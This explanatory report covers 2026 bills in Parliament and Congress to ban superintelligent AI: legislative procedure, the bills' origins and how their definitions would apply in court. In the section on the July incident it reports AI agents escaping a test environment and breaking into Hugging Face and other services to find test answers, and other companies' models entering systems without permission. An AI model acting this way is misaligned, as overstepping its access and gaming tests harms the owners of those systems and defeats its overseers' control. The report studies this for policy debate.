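# Bills to ban superintelligent AI, and how legislators get technical advice on AI

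## What superintelligence is and how a legislature can act on it

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that would outperform people at nearly all cognitive tasks, from writing software to planning a military campaign. Nobody has built it, but several leading AI companies have made it their goal. In September 2026, legislators introduced bills in the UK Parliament and the US Congress that would make building it a crime. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the British bill, and Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, introduced the American one.

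### From the "ultraintelligent machine" to a petition

The idea of superintelligence is about sixty years old. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), Irving John Good, a mathematician who had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team, defined such a machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one than people can, which could design one better still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Most of the present dispute is about that condition. Good himself wanted the machine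 built, and the paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building it early. Researchers now call the loop of machines designing better machines recursive self-improvement. It would begin with automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of building better AI.

The wording most people now see comes from the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies. On 22 October 2025 it published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, whose signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that developers will do it "safely and controllably". More than 70,000 people have signed it. The first signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern AI, alongside Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist,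 and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser.

The institute has not been consistent about what it wants prohibited. The text around the statement describes AI that can significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks. The press release, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), uses "most" cognitive tasks, a lower threshold. A system that beat every human at mathematics, programming and medical diagnosis, but could not run a school, might meet the second definition but not the first. This inconsistency does little harm in a petition, but a law that sends people to prison needs a more precise definition, and both bills supply their own legal definitions.

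The same release included a US poll in which 64% of respondents said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, claimed that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. He seems to have counted everyone except the 5% who supported the unregulated status quo, which presumably includes people with no firm view.

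### Why researchers disagree about the danger

The case for alarm is that developers cannot reliably control the models they have, more capable models will be harder to understand, and the gap could widen faster than people can respond if AI takes over AI research. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, made a similar argument in September 2026, according to CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. That is a personal judgement, since nobody has a method for measuring such a probability. He also admitted that Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning a way to make its aims match what people intend. Melanie Mitchell of the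 Santa Fe Institute told CBS News that today's systems are nowhere near the general capabilities of humans, and Darrell West of the Brookings Institution expects AI to take years, if not decades, to match them fully. Both were disputing when superintelligence will arrive, not arguing that it would be safe. Other critics dismiss the warnings as hype from companies about to sell shares. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 in protest at the AI race, said "This is not a marketing stunt", according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'*.

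Governments have not settled the matter either, so any legislature that acts now does so while its own experts are unsure. In late November 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests AI models, described itself as "highly uncertain" about the pace of progress and warned that capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee them, according to the IBTimes UK article *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

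### How a bill passes at Westminster

A British bill goes through the same stages in the House of Commons and the House of Lords. First reading is a formality. Members first debate and vote on the bill's principle at second reading. A committee then examines the bill clause by clause, and the full House considers the result at report stage. At third reading, the House accepts or rejects the whole bill for the last time. Once both Houses agree on a text, the monarch gives royal assent.

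A bill can move fast when the government backs it. As of 9 June 2026, UK Parliament listed the government's *National Security (State Threats) Bill* (2026) as newly introduced in the Commons. By 19 August, UK Parliament listed it as the *National Security (State Threats) Act 2026* (2026).

Sobel is not a minister, so the British ban bill is a private member's bill, which has a much harder route through Parliament. An MP can introduce such a bill in three ways. Twenty MPs win a place in a lottery at the start of each session. Others can use a ten-minute speech to ask permission to introduce a bill, or present one without a speech or debate. All these bills then compete for time on thirteen Fridays a session, and the lottery winners' bills come first. The Hansard Society's *Private Members' Bills* (2019) puts the total time at about 65 hours.

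The Friday rules favour opponents. Speeches have no time limit in practice, so one or two MPs can talk until 2.30 pm, when the debate stops and the bill goes back in the queue. Supporters can force a vote only if 100 MPs back a closure motion, which is difficult because most members are in their constituencies on Fridays. A bill that the House has not reached by 2.30 can still pass second reading, but a single objection, often from the government, blocks it. A bill that needs public money also requires a resolution that only a minister may move, and the committee cannot consider the clauses without it.

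Of the 2,516 private members' bills introduced between 2010 and 2024, 110 became law, according to the Institute for Government's *Private members' bills*. That rate, a little over 4%, overstates the chances of a bill that ministers dislike, because the successes include "handout" bills, which government departments write and give to a willing backbencher. Bills for popular causes fail too. Kim Leadbeater's bill on assisted dying ran out of time after 18 months of debate because, as the Institute for Government explains, a private member's bill has no set timetable and lapses at the end of the session.

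In September 2026 more than 70 MPs and peers asked the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, to back Sobel's bill, and the government replied that a ban was not the right approach, according to Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026). Even if all of them had been MPs and had attended on a Friday, they would have been too few to carry a closure motion.

MPs keep introducing these bills because even one that fails can lead the government to act. In 2018 Christopher Chope, a Conservative backbencher, blocked a private member's bill against "upskirting", which means secretly taking photographs under someone's clothing. The government then introduced its own bill.

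A backbencher can also try to change someone else's bill by proposing an amendment, which is an alteration to the bill's text. An amendment to a government bill benefits from that bill's timetable. Sobel tried this in May 2026 with the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The amendment would have let ministers switch off data centres or AI systems that posed a catastrophic risk, as Computer Weekly reported in *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems*. Eleven MPs supported it. The government did not, and it later rejected the idea of a kill switch, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

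Parliament often leaves the detail of an act to delegated legislation, rules that ministers make later under powers in the act. Some of these rules need a vote in both Houses, but members can normally only accept or reject them, not amend them. The *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, the campaign group ControlAI's published draft of the British ban, relies heavily on delegated legislation. It would require a minister to make regulations on the precautions that AI developers must take, and would leave the minister to set the fines for ignoring them. The technology changes faster than Parliament can legislate, which is a decent reason for this design, but MPs voting on the bill could not yet see how ministers would use these powers.

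### How a bill passes in Congress

In Congress, any member may introduce a bill, and the chamber then refers it to the committee that handles its subject. A bill can get its "second reading" without any debate on its principle. In March 2026, for example, Sanders introduced a different AI bill, and the Senate read it twice and referred it to the Commerce Committee on the same day. Most bills go no further than referral, because committees receive far more than they can consider. The chair, always a member of the majority party, chooses which bills get a hearing or a "markup", the meeting at which members vote on amendments and decide whether to send the bill on.

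In the House, the majority party's leaders generally decide which bills reach the floor. In the Senate, the majority leader usually proposes which bills to take up, but ending debate normally takes three-fifths of senators, so a united minority can stop most bills. Both chambers must pass identical text, which the president can then veto. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber and is rare, so Congress usually has to accommodate the president beforehand (Congressional Research Service, *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress*, 2025).

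Only bills and joint resolutions can become law, and few do. Members of Congress introduced 10,723 of them in 2025, and 69 public laws resulted, according to the Congressional Record's *Interim Résumé of Congressional Activity* (2026). The Congressional Record's *Résumé of Congressional Activity* (2026) gives figures of 5,260 and 34 for January to August 2026. Together, that is about one law for every 155 proposals. This ratio somewhat understates a proposal's chances, because that Congress still had four months left and leaders often fold small bills into large ones. But a bill without support from the committee chair and chamber leaders has very little chance, whatever its merits.

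### Banning, pausing and regulating

Lawmakers who worry about superintelligence have proposed quite different things, and public debate tends to run them together.

A ban prohibits developing superintelligence at all. ControlAI's draft would make it an offence to do so intentionally or recklessly. A developer charged with intentional development could not argue in defence that the work was meant to bring benefits or followed a voluntary safety code. The prohibition would have no expiry date.

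A pause stops work until something else happens. The best-known request for a pause, an open letter of March 2023, asked AI companies to halt the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Sanders's bill of March 2026, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), would halt the construction of AI data centres until Congress passes laws that meet a list of conditions, which could take a very long time. For instance, the laws would have to require federal officials to approve AI products before release and prevent new data centres from raising consumers' electricity bills. One of the laws would also have to explicitly end the moratorium.

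Regulation lets developers build AI systems, subject to rules. In November 2026 the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee asked for a regulator that could demand independent checks of safety claims, pause high-risk training, and delay or prohibit a system's release, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. In the United States, Senator Josh Hawley's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 would fine a company at least $1 million a day for deploying an advanced system without complying with a federal testing programme, according to the text reproduced by congress.wiki.

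Some proposals fit more than one category. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the Future of Life Institute's statement, said it was not a ban "in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it an unequivocal call for a global ban and contrasted it with the temporary pause of 2023. The text supports both readings, since it calls for a prohibition on development and names the conditions for lifting it. The American ban bill contains all three kinds of law. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by the bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, describes a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI that would last until a new federal agency has rules and a review process in place.

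The choice among a ban, a pause and regulation determines who has to act and what they need to know. Under a ban, a developer that thinks it has found a safe method must persuade the legislature to change the law. The law must also define the forbidden systems clearly enough for a court to distinguish them from permitted ones. Opponents of development can prolong a pause by doing nothing, so the wording of the conditions for ending it matters a great deal. Regulation depends mainly on the tests and on whether the officials who run them understand the systems as well as the companies do.

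Members of both legislatures need to know which systems and research the ban bills would forbid, how anyone would enforce the bans, and whether a ban in one country could achieve anything. They also need a way to learn enough to judge the answers. Westminster's procedure gives them little help, because the committee that examines a private member's bill cannot usually call witnesses.

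## How the ban bills reached Parliament and Congress

For nine months before the British bill, backbenchers and peers asked ministers to act on superintelligence, and ministers declined to promise a law. The American sponsors introduced their bill only 20 days after their announcement, but Sanders had been trying to slow AI development since the previous winter.

### The debates that came first

On 10 December 2025, MPs debated AI safety in Westminster Hall, a second debating chamber where members cannot vote on the subject. Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, opened by asking for a government AI bill and perhaps a select committee devoted to AI. Ben Lake of Plaid Cymru, the Welsh nationalist party, went further and called for a prohibition on superintelligence until people could understand and control it. He said the prohibition would work only if the United States and China took part, according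 to the transcript in Parallel Parliament's *Wednesday 10th December 2025* (2025). Lake and the other backbenchers had three minutes each, and most used them to discuss more immediate problems, such as fraud, faked sexual images and chatbots that give children dangerous advice.

Ben Spencer, speaking for the Conservatives, thought it naive to expect hostile states to follow international rules on AI, and wanted Britain to develop its own capabilities quickly. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, answered Lake by describing the government's work with allies on security standards, but did not address the idea of a ban. He said the government preferred to regulate most AI at the point of use, meaning where someone applies it to a task such as choosing job applicants.

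That policy leaves a gap on superintelligence, because the danger campaigners fear begins when a developer builds the system, before anyone uses it. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, made a similar point in the Lords on 8 January 2026, when he asked whether the government was giving developers of general AI a "free pass". Lord Leong replied for the government that AI has several layers, from infrastructure to finished products, and that ministers were still working out which to regulate, according to Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 8th January 2026* (2026).

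Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, had called that debate after the head of MI5 warned that autonomous AI systems might one day evade human control. In his speech, which ControlAI helped him with, Fairfax asked the government to recognise publicly that superintelligence could cause human extinction, to prevent its development in Britain, and to champion an international agreement banning it. Sobel's bill later combined the last two requests.

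Baroness Harding, another Conservative, suggested a slower route, an inquiry like the one the philosopher Mary Warnock led for the government in the early 1980s on the ethics of embryo research. Warnock's inquiry proposed that scientists should not experiment on human embryos for more than 14 days, at a time when they could keep one alive for only about two days. Harding thought a similar inquiry could settle what people want from advanced AI before developers are able to build it. A ban on superintelligence would be harder to apply than a 14-day limit, though, because there is no agreed test for when an AI system has become superintelligent.

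The Lords returned to the subject three weeks later, when Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, asked the government to propose an international moratorium. He pointed out that countries had agreed a nuclear arms treaty during the Cold War and a ban on chemical weapons after it. Some peers who shared his worries doubted that a moratorium could be agreed or enforced. Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative, called one "highly desirable" but saw no chance of it while Donald Trump was president. Lord Tarassenko, an independent peer and engineer, had spoken to colleagues at the AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research, and concluded that nobody could enforce a moratorium. He preferred an ethics commission and consultation on a law requiring companies to open their models to government testers. Even Lord Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat who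 called a moratorium and binding international regulation humanity's only hope, admitted that enforcing them would be harder than agreeing them, according to Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 29th January 2026* (2026).

Labour's manifesto had pledged binding regulation of the most powerful AI models, but the government had not kept that promise. In December 2025 Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, told the Westminster Hall debate that the Technology Secretary had offered to legislate where she saw a need but had not committed to an AI bill. MPs who wanted something less than a ban were therefore also waiting for legislation.

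### The July incident

The bills' sponsors in both countries cite the same event. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped an environment where it was testing their hacking skills. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* reported that the agents reached the open internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find answers that would help them complete the test. More than 1,000 agents were involved, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach, according to the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*.

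Anthropic and Meta then disclosed break-ins by their own models, and Sanders's office described all three companies' cases as AI escaping human control. This fits OpenAI's case best. Anthropic said its models had internet access because of a misunderstanding with its testing partner, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). Meta blamed a configuration error, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026). In both cases people had left a way out by mistake, but the models still broke into systems they had no permission to enter.

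None of the three companies said that its models were superintelligent. The incidents are good evidence that developers can lose control of the systems they already have. They support a ban on superintelligence only if a much more capable system would be harder to contain and its escape harder to reverse. Someone who rejected that claim could cite the same incidents in favour of stricter rules for testing.

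The idea behind the bills predates the events of July, though those events help explain the bills' timing. Fairfax had asked for a British ban in January, and Sobel had proposed a power to shut down dangerous systems in May. The change was greater in the United States, where Sanders went from asking for a pause in AI development to calling for a permanent ban on superintelligence about six weeks after OpenAI's disclosure.

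### Sobel's bill

ControlAI wrote its draft with Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, and intended it as a first step towards an international agreement, according to the group's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. It published the text on 7 September 2026, and Sobel introduced the bill the next day with a ten-minute speech.

At that point, such a bill needs only a title and a summary, according to Parallel Parliament, and the sponsor may not have submitted the clauses yet. The summary that Stan quoted in September, a prohibition on the "development, deployment and operation" of superintelligent systems, matches the opening of ControlAI's draft. The draft is therefore the best guide to what Sobel wants Parliament to pass, although he could still change it.

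Sobel had already made his case in PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*. He argued that nobody would control a superintelligent system built with anything like today's methods, and that it would threaten the country that built it as much as any other. This was his answer to people who see superintelligence as a weapon that Britain or its allies should have first. He also cited Geoffrey Irving, until recently the chief scientific officer of the AI Security Institute, who had said that the best plan was not to build superintelligence yet.

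The government turned the bill down on the day Sobel introduced it. Ministers would not support a ban but were "exploring" narrower measures against national security risks, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026).

The letter from more than 70 MPs and peers followed three days later. The signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. John McDonnell, from the left of the Labour Party, signed alongside Zac Goldsmith, a former Conservative minister, and Arlene Foster, a former first minister of Northern Ireland. They asked Burnham to back the bill and to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to pursue an international agreement.

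Sobel has also mentioned a coalition of more than 125 parliamentarians who recognise superintelligence as a security threat and back binding regulation of the most powerful AI. The coalition's size does not measure support for his bill, because a member could hold both views and still oppose a ban, as several peers did in January.

### What happened on 13 November

The Commons was due to give the bill its second reading on Friday 13 November. The House sat that day, but Sobel's bill was not among the 22 private members' bills on its agenda, according to UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026), so MPs neither debated it nor voted on it. The agenda has no explanation for the bill's absence and no new date. A sponsor can postpone a second reading, so the absence does not mean the House rejected the bill. A bill that misses its date can come back on a later Friday in the same session.

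Sobel seems to have lost little by missing that day's business. The first bill would have required planning permission to turn a home into a second home or holiday let. It stalled even though it had supporters from three parties and the Welsh government already had a similar policy. Its sponsor, the Liberal Democrat Andrew George, said that ministers had blocked it, according to ABC Money's *Second-home planning bill stalls at second reading* (2026). Thirteen of the other 21 bills belonged to Christopher Chope, the MP for Christchurch, who had blocked the upskirting bill in 2018.

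Bills near the bottom of such a list usually get a few seconds. On 11 July 2025, the clerk read out the title of a bill on the Bank of England's inflation targets, some members called "Object", and the House put it off until September, according to Parallel Parliament's *Friday 11th July 2025* (2025). A bill with the same title was on the list again on 13 November 2026. Without government help, Sobel's bill will most likely be put off in the same way.

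Lake did secure a debate on advanced AI outside the Friday sittings, scheduled for 19 November in the main Commons chamber. It was to be the first debate there on regulating such systems, according to *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026). Lake planned to ask for limits on what he called runaway machine intelligence and binding rules for the most powerful systems.

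On 30 November, Burnham partly met the letter's second request. He told the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of Commons committees, that he wanted the G20 to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI at its November 2027 summit, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). He proposed four principles for it: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks, independent experts should be able to check their work, and AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors. He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

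None of the four principles would prohibit superintelligence. A company could comply with all of them and still try to build it, provided it could show that people remained in control. Burnham's position had nevertheless changed considerably in under three months, though it is hard to say how much of that was due to the bill. He credited briefings from the AI Security Institute and conversations with the heads of AI companies. A cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which he said had involved AI tools, had also just forced some of the department's services offline.

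### From data centres to a ban in Congress

Sanders began with jobs and infrastructure. In December 2025 he told CNN that Congress had not seriously discussed what AI would do to workers, according to Bowden's *Bernie Sanders calls for pause in AI development*. His data centre moratorium bill, S. 4214, followed in March 2026. Halting data centre construction would limit the computing capacity available for every use of AI, including harmless ones. The ban bill would directly target the most advanced systems, but it would have to define them.

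Sanders and Casar introduced the ban bill on 23 September, as S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House, according to their press release of that day (*Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, in Orlando Advocate). Some outlets, including MeriTalk, wrongly reported that they had introduced it on 3 September, when they announced "forthcoming legislation" and published a summary.

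Axios described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence. His partner, Casar, chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, the main group of left-wing Democrats in Congress. After the November elections, another Democrat, Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, called for the same combination of a pause, a regulator and a permanent ban (Landes, 2026, *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*).

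Some support came from inside the AI companies. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill, saying that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that nobody should take that gamble. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, considered an existential catastrophe the most likely result of the present course, according to Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*. The views of two employees are little evidence of how common such views are among their colleagues.

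The most important opponent is Trump. The week the bill was introduced, he told the UN General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI, and that whichever country wins superintelligence wins outright. Chinese President Xi Jinping was visiting Washington that week, and Sanders urged Trump to use the visit to seek a joint ban. Trump's own policy on testing is voluntary. In June he had signed an order setting up a process for developers to share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

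Several people who want action on AI also stopped short of endorsing the ban. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, responded by calling for an agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards. Casar acknowledged that some critics, including some in the technology industry, objected to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), he replied that no other industry gets to set its own limits based on how much risk it is willing to take. That is a good argument against relying on voluntary promises, but it does not address the concern that China would continue developing the technology.

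### What the midterms change

Both versions of the bill are in committee and will not become law. The 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and every bill not enacted by then lapses, including S. 4214. Sanders plans to reintroduce the ban in the new Congress, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026). Reintroduced bills get new numbers and start the legislative process again.

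It will start in better conditions, because the Democrats won both chambers in November. From January, a sympathetic committee chair could give the bill a hearing, which it would struggle to get from Republicans. Members could then question scientists and company executives about the bill, which may be the most its supporters can expect for now. Passing it would still take some Republican votes in the Senate. Unless Trump changed his mind, it would also need many more Republican votes in both chambers to override a veto. The Democrats are not united behind a ban, as Khanna's response suggests.

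Sanders made the case again in a Senate speech on 2 December, calling AI a national emergency. He said that he was not an expert but that Congress should start listening to people who were. He also said that 81% of Americans think Congress is doing too little to regulate AI, that 70% oppose data centres in their communities, and that 46 of the 47 communities that voted on data centres chose to halt or limit them, according to Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'*.

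Landes gives a less sweeping count of the local votes, with about 45 measures on the midterm ballot and about 33 restrictive ones passing. More importantly, voters' main concerns were electricity bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure. Voters can reject a data centre for those reasons without having any view on superintelligence. The polling on regulation is more relevant, but someone who wants Congress to do more might want product testing or child protection rather than a ban.

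Legislatures that have already passed AI laws have mostly chosen regulation. Mohamed said Britain should follow the examples of the European Union, California and New York, and Clement-Jones added South Korea. Baroness Foster told the Lords about a declaration urging parliaments to adopt common rules for AI. It came from a conference in Kuala Lumpur co-hosted by an employee of the Commonwealth Parliamentary Association. But Shockat Adam, an independent MP, pointed out that California had failed to enact a bill against catastrophic AI risks although four in five Americans supported it. He blamed industry lobbying.

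### What a bill can do without passing

Both bills are unlikely to pass. Sobel's has a lower chance than the 4% average for private members' bills, because often only the bills of members who won the lottery make progress.

Sobel wrote that his bill might not deliver an international agreement by itself, but that it would "compel the government to reckon with the threats on our doorstep". MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) points out that backbenchers often introduce bills to draw attention to an issue. A bill also gives supporters something specific to sign and obliges ministers to take a position. Sobel's bill did reasonably well by that measure, because the government had to say publicly that it opposed a ban and admitted at the same time that it was considering something narrower. Axios similarly judged that even a failed bill would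 show that Sanders saw an audience for much tougher AI policy.

The objection is that bans that cannot pass draw effort away from narrower laws that might. Campaigners have limited time, and so do the few legislators who follow AI closely. Seventy parliamentarians who write to the Prime Minister about a ban could instead write about Tarassenko's idea of giving government testers legal powers. Proposing a ban may also help opponents portray any safety rule as an attempt to stop AI altogether.

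So far there is little sign that the ban bills are crowding out narrower ones. In Britain the narrower law had stalled well before Sobel introduced his bill, and a ten-minute speech takes up almost none of the time a government bill would need. Sobel also continued to support his own narrower proposal, the shutdown power, and encouraged the Lords to take it up in the autumn. In Washington, ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to speed up pending AI oversight bills in September, the same month Sanders and Casar introduced their ban legislation. The risk would be more serious if the new Congress came close to agreeing on one of the oversight bills and supporters of a ban voted against it as too weak.

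## How the bills define superintelligence

To convict someone of building superintelligence, a court needs a way to tell it apart from permitted AI. The British draft defines superintelligence by the damage a system could do to the state, while the American bill defines it mainly by comparison with people. The two definitions would cover different systems, and a court would rely heavily on expert witnesses to apply either one.

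### The British draft

Clause 2 of ControlAI's draft defines an AI system as one "capable of adapting its behaviour" in ways its developers did not fully specify in advance. That includes chatbots, but also a spam filter that learns from the messages people delete. Clause 3 is much narrower. It defines an "artificial superintelligence system" as an AI system that "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" certain human authorities, namely the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police.

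Clause 3 does not mention intelligence or human performance. It would therefore cover a system that was mediocre at most things but could take over police and military networks, and it might not cover one that outdid every scientist at science but had no way of getting round the authorities. An AI that good at science could probably find weaknesses in computer networks too, but a prosecutor would have to prove that it could.

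The most important word in the definition is "can". A system qualifies because of what it is able to do, even if it has never done it and nobody wants it to. A developer might argue that its safeguards make the damage impossible, and clause 3 does not settle whether that defence would work. But under clause 8, a court deciding whether a developer was reckless could not give credit for extra precautions meant to manage the risks from a superintelligence rather than prevent its development. ControlAI therefore seems to have wanted to cover dangerous abilities even in a system that its developer keeps under control.

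The draft does not define "serious damage" or "security". Parliament and the courts are not among the listed authorities, so a system that could rig elections would count as superintelligence only if a judge accepted that rigging elections subverted the government. The ban also binds the Crown, so it applies to the state. An adaptive cyber weapon that the army built to use against other countries could be an illegal superintelligence if it could disable Britain's own forces.

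### The American bill

Sanders and Casar give two alternative definitions of superintelligence, one based on comparison with human performance and the other on the ability to disempower humanity. They changed the wording of both between the summary they published on 3 September and the press release of 23 September, when they introduced the bill.

| | 3 September summary (Sanders and Casar) | 23 September release (Orlando Advocate) |
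|---|---|---|
| Level of ability | "match or exceed" human performance | "exceeds" human performance |
| Breadth | "a broad range of domains or tasks" | "most domains" |
| Systems without the abilities yet | included if they "can easily be modified to exhibit" them | not mentioned |
| Threat to humanity | able to "plan and execute" its disempowerment | able to "destroy or disempower" it |
| Threat to the US government | "overthrowing or undermining" it | "overthrowing" it |

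Both documents are summaries, and a court would apply the bill itself. The Associated Press, which received the bill before anyone else, also used the word "exceeds" in its story, which the Los Angeles Times ran as *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. The change is therefore probably not limited to the press release. The story also mentions the ability to "plan and execute" humanity's destruction or disempowerment, a phrase that isn't in the release.

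The change from "match or exceed" to "exceeds" narrows the ban considerably. The earlier wording would have banned not only superintelligence but also AI that matches people across the board, which is roughly what the industry calls artificial general intelligence (AGI). Reporters could easily miss the difference. MeriTalk described the 3 September proposal as a ban on systems that "surpass human intelligence" and then gave the "match or exceed" definition in the next paragraph.

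The later wording does not specify which humans a system must exceed. A model could be better at diagnosing illness than the average adult but worse than the average doctor. The classification also depends on how domains are counted. Suppose a model outperforms people at mathematics, programming and translation, but not at teaching, negotiation, design or management. It exceeds human performance in three of seven domains, so it would be legal. If an expert witness treated algebra, geometry and statistics as separate domains, the same model would exceed human performance in five of nine and count as a superintelligence.

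The part about disempowerment is closer to the British draft. It seems to set a higher bar because it concerns all of humanity, but a system that could only overthrow the federal government might still qualify, since the release counts that as a way to disempower humanity. Removing "undermining" helped, because a critic could have argued that any chatbot that spreads persuasive lies about elections undermines the government.

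The day before the sponsors introduced the bill, Trump announced that government documents would replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. The bill's definition would still apply in court, but a member of Congress who reads in a federal report that hospitals use "super intelligence" could easily conclude that the bill would shut down the hospitals' AI systems.

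### Hawley and Blumenthal's definition

Congress already had a definition to work from in S. 2938, a testing bill by Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat (AGORA, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, 2025). Under that definition, a superintelligence must have all three of the following characteristics. It must be able to work autonomously and effectively "for long stretches of time in open-ended environments" towards broad objectives. It must "match or exceed" human performance across "most domains or tasks". And it must potentially be able to modify or enhance itself in ways that "could plausibly circumvent human control or oversight". An AI that someone could easily modify to have all three also counts.

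The 3 September summary of the ban bill used almost the same words about human performance and easy modification, so Sanders and Casar probably borrowed them. They left out the requirements on autonomy and self-modification, which made their definition much broader.

Some loose wording, such as "potentially" and "plausibly", is less risky in Hawley and Blumenthal's bill because the bill would not ban superintelligence. It would have the Department of Energy test advanced systems, help Congress judge whether any could become superintelligent, and develop options for the government's response, including nationalisation. A mistake about the definition might lead officials to prepare for the wrong system, whereas under the ban bill it could send an engineer to prison.

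### Applying the definitions to a current model

OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, the same day Sanders and Casar announced their bill. The company's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios. Suppose both ban bills were already law and prosecutors wanted to prove that Astra was a superintelligence.

Both sides can cite Astra's published results. It scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. But on the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents real freelance projects, only about 21% of its work was at least as good as a human professional's, according to figures its competitor Anthropic published in November.

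American prosecutors would struggle to show that Astra "exceeds" people in "most domains", so it would probably escape the ban. They could call Epoch AI's staff to explain how few people could solve the FrontierMath problems. The defence would call the people who judged the freelance work, and both sides would need experts on what a domain is.

Prosecutors would have had a better case under the 3 September wording, because a "broad range" of domains can be fewer than half of them and Astra would only have to match people. They could also call Brockman to testify. He would be uncomfortable explaining his remark to a jury, but it would be weak evidence, since AGI has no agreed definition and company presidents tend to praise their products.

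Even a clear verdict on Astra might not help for long. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, scored 41% on the same freelance projects, about twice Astra's score. A court would need new evidence for each model, and a trial could easily take longer than the time between releases.

In Britain, the dispute would be over whether Astra could get past the authorities. Nobody would seriously contest that it is an AI system under clause 2, and any competent computer scientist could testify to that. The best evidence on clause 3 would be the July incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and, as OpenAI later acknowledged, four other publicly available services. Prosecutors would have to show that Astra was at least as capable as the models OpenAI was testing in July. Even then, they would have proved only that it could defeat some companies' security, not that it could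 defeat an army or a police force.

To go further, they would need testers from the AI Security Institute to describe Astra's hacking skills, and officials from the intelligence services or the armed forces to say whether their own defences would hold. Those officials would be reluctant to discuss weaknesses in open court. Testers can measure parts of the threat, for instance by letting a model attack a copy of a government network. But nobody can safely test whether a system could defeat the state, so that judgement would rest on expert opinion. On the public evidence, Astra probably doesn't meet the definition. The American wording on disempowering humanity would also depend on expert opinion, because that ability can't be safely tested either.

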